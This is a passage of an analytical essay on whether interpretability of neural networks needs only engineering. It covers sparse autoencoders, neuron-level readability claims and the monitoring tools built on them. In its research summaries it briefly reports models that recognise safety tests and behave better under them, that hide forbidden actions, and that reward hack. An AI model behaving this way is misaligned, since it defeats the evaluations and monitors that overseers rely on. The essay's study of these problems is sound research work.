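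OpenAI met a similar limit the same year with 16 million features for GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the real activity with the rebuilt activity, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set of features. Finding them all with the existing method would take much more computing power than training the model had taken, so they concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Whether that counts as engineering is debatable, because a better algorithm can be a refinement or a new method. Another problem is harder to attribute to a lack of computing power. Many features seem to be spread over several layers, so an autoencoder applied to one layer captures only part of each, and the team wrote that it didn't yet know how to solve this. Less than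 eight months after the announcement that the next obstacle was engineering, the team divided the limits of its work into superficial ones and "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research".

### Tests with random networks

An engineer needs to know whether a change has made the product better. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare an autoencoder's features with, so researchers have relied on indirect scores. One is the share of variance explained. Another, called automated interpretability, has a language model describe a feature and then tests whether the description predicts where the feature is active.

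A simple way to check such scores is to apply them to a model that can't have learned anything. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by shuffling their small model's weights. The autoencoder then found many features that responded to a single token, and others that made little sense. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would.

The check was less reassuring in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on a family of finished models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings the two got similar interpretability scores. The gap was clear in the smallest models, which fits the 2023 result, but narrowed in the larger ones.

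This doesn't mean that the features of trained models are illusions. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as they should if they stand for more abstract ideas. Text has structure that remains after it passes through a random network, and a feature that responds only to the word "nature" is easy to describe. So simple features score as well as interesting ones on the usual measure.

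In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Missing the rare ones is a serious weakness for safety work, where the behavior that matters most may be rare. The results also mean that the 65 percent of the variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet is little evidence of how many of its real features the team had found.

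Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values on real language models. These did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what the model knows. This is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it appears, because the other parts could still learn, and in one version the random directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which left considerable room to adapt.

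The same experiments partly support the engineering view. When all the invented features were equally common, one autoencoder design recovered 99.9 percent of them while the other three found almost none, so a better design can make an enormous difference. But the experimenters could see this difference only because they already knew what the features were. On a real model, the successful design and the failed ones might have looked equally good.

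### DeepMind's practical tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and in March 2025 published disappointing results from practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit directly to a model's activity, using labeled examples, to detect one thing. The prediction was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of a particular piece of knowledge from a model.

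Anthropic had reported the opposite in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues found in a few case studies that features were easier to interpret than probes and better at changing Claude's behavior. However, they had fitted the probes to very few examples and warned that the result might not apply more widely. Features may well be most useful to someone who has few examples or doesn't yet know what to look for. DeepMind's team also found autoencoders useful for discovering things it hadn't expected.

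The team was most critical of its own methods. It had spent months making its reconstructions more accurate without knowing how accurate they had to be, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make any activity interpretable. Fusion researchers at Livermore, by contrast, could compare each shot with the yield that ignition required.

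### Two changes of direction

In December 2025 DeepMind's team announced that it had given up the aim of complete reverse-engineering in favor of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first, including asking the model or reading its written reasoning. Nanda and colleagues said they made the change mainly because models had become capable enough to make new questions testable, progress toward full understanding had been disappointing in their own team and elsewhere, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act on their own and reason at length. They added that they couldn't rule out success with more time and money.

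Some readers objected in the post's comments. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that demanding results within ten years drives out the curiosity that leads to breakthroughs. Another, who had been skeptical of the field for years, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. Both commenters, from opposite sides, treated full understanding as a scientific problem.

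Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team's main aim had historically been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and that it now favored work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Most of the reasons he gave are about urgency:

- **Hidden reasoning.** Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.
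- **Investigations.** Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding out why often depends on what was going on inside the model at the time.
- **Training.** Developers want to anticipate how a change in training will affect a model's behavior.

These would be good reasons to change priorities even if the original plan had been going well, so the change is weak evidence about the 2023 claim. But Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. His statement and DeepMind's disappointment are better evidence, because they come from the people who had the most reason to report progress.

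### What the tools can do

The practical results are much more encouraging. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of bad behavior on the existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team found the pattern of activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of bad behavior rose to about 8 percent. Nanda and colleagues cite the case as an example for their own program to follow, because a partial understanding of Claude was enough to repair a broken test.

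Researchers have also traced circuits, the paths by which features influence one another, and in March 2025 Anthropic published some for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the team asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before it answered "Austin". The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, which is impressive for a commercial model but far from a full account.

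A newer method describes a model's internal activity in words instead of using a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to write the description and a second copy to rebuild the activity from it. A better description lets the second copy rebuild the activity more accurately. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the auditors checked them with other methods.

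According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that turn activity into text, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts a model uses in the middle of its reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so independent tests would be welcome.

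Some researchers still pursue full understanding. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on it, and lists Olah among them. Anthropic also hasn't abandoned the older tools. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders valuable and presents a new variety. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong diagnosis.

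### The scores

In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to break complex networks down into parts that people can understand, and that it hoped eventually to "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside". It gave no date for either aim, so we can't judge the claim by whether they were achieved on time.

| Aim | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full understanding of a large model | Too early | No date | Too early | Undecided |
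| Useful tools for monitoring and steering | Fails | No date | Passes | Held in part |

So far, the claim looks more wrong than right. Within eight months, Anthropic's own researchers listed problems that needed new research, and two of the leading teams have since put their main effort elsewhere. A deadline would probably have settled the matter, but the claim had none, people are still working on the problem, and the claim concerned only the next obstacle. A defender could say that scaling up was the next thing to do and that the scientific obstacles came after it. That reading fits the wording, but it leaves very little of the reassurance that most people would have taken from the claim.

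The second verdict could go either way. The claim fails the test on new science because the monitors rely on descriptions in ordinary language, a method nobody had in 2023. A lenient judge could answer that the claim held, since the method is still an autoencoder, with sentences in place of features, and probes and steering, which are older than the claim, already do part of the job. A strict judge would leave this verdict undecided too, arguing that the aim is unmet as long as Anthropic doesn't trust the monitors as its main defense.

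## The 2026 claims that neural networks are already readable

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most individual neurons in large AI models already make sense. Anthropic was optimistic in 2023 because it had used sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition, the overlapping of unrelated features. Cammarata thinks there was hardly any superposition, and that researchers can therefore study a network directly instead of training a second one to separate its features.

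### The evidence Cammarata thinks the field misread

Cammarata had helped gather much of this evidence himself. The most famous example was the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. He now believes the neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

In another example, from 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car neuron whose output seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing information about the car in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron should combine the dog neurons' activity to recover that information. Cammarata now says that none does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

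Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep networks learn, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. This is a good test because superposition should be worst in networks with the fewest neurons. But it covers only one kind of image network, and the person who proposed the hypothesis also judged the neurons.

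Cammarata has another explanation for most neurons that still seem to have several jobs. He thinks each starts with one job and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the 2023 calculation by Bricken and colleagues, a neuron could also have two jobs without superposition, but the jobs didn't need to be related. Cammarata expects that a neuron's jobs usually are.

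Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. In newer models a neuron's activity can be negative as well as positive, so he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function and about 7 percent have two related ones, while 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. The tools and the models have both improved since then, but the two figures come from different tests. Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single function. He kept it in the essay partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

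Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and recommends "rapid normal science on the network itself". Normal science is the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for research within an accepted framework. Cammarata is therefore saying that science remains to be done, though it may be routine. This is a weaker claim than Anthropic's in 2023, and the three tests for engineering-only claims don't apply to it, though many of his readers may have taken him to mean that only engineering remains.

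### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token. When the researchers kept only the strongest activations of the expert neurons, about 7.8 percent of the total, the model's loss rose by just 2.9 percent. This means that few of these neurons matter much at any one moment, but it doesn't show that people can understand them.

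The tests of understanding used AI agents, which experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model then used the descriptions in three ways:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text. This is fairly easy, since a neuron for Colorado has little to do with most random passages.
- It simulated a neuron's strong activity token by token. The simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
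- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is the most convincing result, because the text didn't exist when the agents wrote the descriptions.

Most of the neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. But Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and that the descriptions of neurons worked best when the neurons were strongly active.

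Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite view in *NeuronScope*. They assume that neurons with several distinct meanings are widespread in language models, and they built a system of several AI agents to describe them. The two sides disagree partly about whether to look at a neuron's inputs or its output.

Shone and Dunlap looked at the output of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on 23 November 2026 as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but its output shows a single one, because in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

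In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, though most of those neurons stood for something related to that fact. The study therefore supports Cammarata's view of what single neurons mean, but it also shows that knowing what one neuron means seldom explains how a model recalls a fact.

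### The objections and the replies

Some readers called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but several specialists were unimpressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

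Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that he wasn't offering a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. The word "hunch" was fair in October but is less fair now that the companion paper and the Anthropic Fellows study have provided measurements. Nanda's judgment holds up better, because neither new study shows that readable neurons make it easier to explain models that reason at length and act on their own.

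A third study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested whether Goodfire's result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent. In all four model families that don't use mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

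| Family | Weights in the smallest and largest models | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own figure also looks less impressive when all the active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the model's shared expert, which is always on, untouched. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. This may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less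 on the token.

These results don't refute Cammarata's claim that each neuron has an understandable job, because he didn't claim that a model uses few neurons. They do show that the work of explaining a whole model grows with its size, even if every neuron is readable. The researchers plan to check Cammarata's 90 percent figure in a separate study.

### Why naming the parts doesn't explain the behavior

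Suppose two small models each have two neurons, and we can name all of them. Neuron D is 1 if a request is dangerous, and neuron T is 1 if the text looks like a safety test. Both are 0 otherwise. The first model refuses a request when 2D is at least 2. The second refuses when D + T is at least 2.

| Text | D | T | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request in a safety test | 1 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
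| The same request from an ordinary user | 1 | 0 | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless question | 0 | 0 | Answers | Answers |

The neurons have the same names in both models, but only the first model is safe. The models differ in the weights that connect the neurons to the decision. Anyone can read those weights here, because there are only two per model. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons needed for one token form about 41 billion pairs. Most probably don't matter, but somebody has to find the ones that do.

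A small share of unexplained neurons also matters more in a larger circuit. If researchers understand 97 percent of neurons, a circuit of 100 will contain about three that they don't. If the unexplained neurons are distributed at random, the chance that researchers understand all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Whether the three unexplained neurons are important depends on the circuit.

Cammarata's 90 percent refers to the parts that have a name, and Hilton's 0.01 percent refers to how well people understand the workings of the whole, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look. A researcher could name nearly every neuron and still be unable to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

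Tracing how the parts interact has been slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published in 2025 alongside Anthropic's circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If 30 words take three hours and the work grows only in proportion to length, 3,000 words of reasoning would take 300 hours. Anthropic said that it would need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, for texts of that length. It also called interpretability "a significant scientific challenge", 17 months after announcing that the next obstacle was engineering.

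### Amodei's goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more practical goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a goal, not a forecast, and he didn't say that only engineering remained. It is still easier to check than the 2023 claim, which had no date.

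"By 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026, or the end of it. Allowing the forecast twice its original two years gives a final deadline of 2029. The forecast is undecided for now, and Anthropic's monitors are not yet its main defense.

Amodei didn't say how often a tool must succeed to be reliable, or how to count problems nobody has found. In a fair test, one group would plant many different faults in models, and another would look for them using only the models' internal activity, without knowing which models were faulty. How much the result showed would depend on whether the planted faults resembled natural ones.

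Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took a step in this direction by comparing the neurons of altered models with those of the originals. This helped an AI auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into the altered models. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Amodei wants to detect this kind of problem because a model with hidden knowledge may pass an ordinary test. But neurons, though readable, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

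### A working version and a theory

The seven questions drawn from the older cases have different answers for a full explanation of a large model than for tools like those Amodei wants.

Nobody has yet produced a complete explanation of a language model, even on a small scale. The closest anyone has come is with the retrained InceptionV1, which Cammarata feels he mostly understands, but that model only classifies images. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a language model's behavior on one grammar test. The result is impressive, but the task is narrow and has a known answer, somewhat like the sixty Russian sentences of 1954. The tools have a better record, because Anthropic has already used them to repair a misleading test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model.

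The field also lacks a theory that predicts how well its methods will work on larger models. Its best-known theory was superposition, and researchers now disagree about where, or whether, it occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, the neurons may be readable while the signals passing between them remain hard to separate. Low's group at NASA had a clear definition of an orbit, but *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that interpretability lacks a clear account of what a circuit is or where one ends.

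### Scale and worst cases

Larger models have brought surprises, such as the features that Anthropic found spread over several layers of Claude 3 Sonnet. But Cammarata's image networks stayed readable at every size he tried, and he reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of weights. If Goodfire can support that with detailed evidence, it will be a good reason to expect fewer surprises. Surprises at larger scales also didn't prevent success with rockets or self-driving cars.

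For safety, success depends on the worst case, and the new neuron studies mostly report averages. A 2.9 percent rise in average loss could mean that a model does slightly worse on everything. It could also mean that 999 tokens in 1,000 are unaffected and the loss on the other one is 30 times higher:

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 30 = 1.029

The first possibility would not be worrying, but the second could include the situations that a safety monitor is meant to catch. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks for results on unusual texts, such as nonsense, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. The post also proposes testing whether an explanation of a model's behavior is more informative than the prompt itself. An explanation that points to a neuron detecting Colorado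 in a sentence about Colorado may not pass this test.

### The finish line, the aim and the motives

Outsiders can't yet measure how close anyone is to a full explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and standard software found seemingly meaningful brain activity. They point out that sparse autoencoders and other popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. Goodfire's tests partly do this, because a wrong description would make bad predictions. Amodei's goal is easier to measure than a full explanation, once somebody defines what counts as a problem.

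DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams now put practical safety work ahead of full understanding, so the aim has already narrowed, as it did in both of the older claims that failed. Cammarata is trying to widen it again, but his essay is too recent to judge whether he will keep to the wider aim. The goal of building useful tools hasn't narrowed since 2023.

Those making the claims have a lot to gain. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an investor's podcast page, describes Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussing breakthroughs in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders. But Cammarata was rejecting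 that method, which his company had promoted, along with his own earlier conclusions. He deserves some credit for changing his mind publicly, though in the older cases motive was a poor guide to whether the claims proved true.

Based on these answers, the claim that only engineering remains before a full explanation of neural networks is more like the claims that failed than those that held, mainly because there is neither a working small version nor an adequate theory. The claim is stronger for the tools, which already do part of what they are meant to do on commercial models.

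### Three ways in which interpretability is different

Interpretability researchers can inspect every weight in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, whereas cancer researchers have never had a complete record of every molecule in a tumor. Before the dispute over Cammarata's essay, Potts argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that networks are closed systems that people built, so understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things. Experiments are also faster. The 23-model study appeared 18 days after the paper it tested, while a cancer trial can take years. These advantages should raise the estimate, both for reaching the aim and for doing so on time, but only modestly, because researchers could already read every weight in 2023 and still didn't know what most of them were for. Outsiders also can't inspect the leading companies'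 private models.

AI systems can now do much of the research. Goodfire's agents ran experiments on neurons and described them, and Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons for some of their tests. Describing a million neurons would be hopeless for a small team but is realistic for thousands of agents. Their work makes it more likely that somebody will reach the aim, and probably sooner. It doesn't make existing methods more likely to be enough, since a new principle discovered by an AI would still be new science. Agents can also produce plausible but wrong explanations faster than people can check them, so the benefit depends on having good tests.

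Neural networks also keep changing while researchers study them. The human genome was practically the same in 2003 as in 1990, but a team that needed five years to explain a 2026 model would finish after the model was obsolete. Current methods might also fail on future designs that process information differently. These problems lower the estimate, more for a full explanation than for tools that developers can refit to each model. The effect could be smaller if the methods carry over to new models, as Cammarata expects. In his account, engineers accidentally made deep networks easier to read while trying to make them learn better. Further changes made for that purpose could just as easily make networks harder to read.
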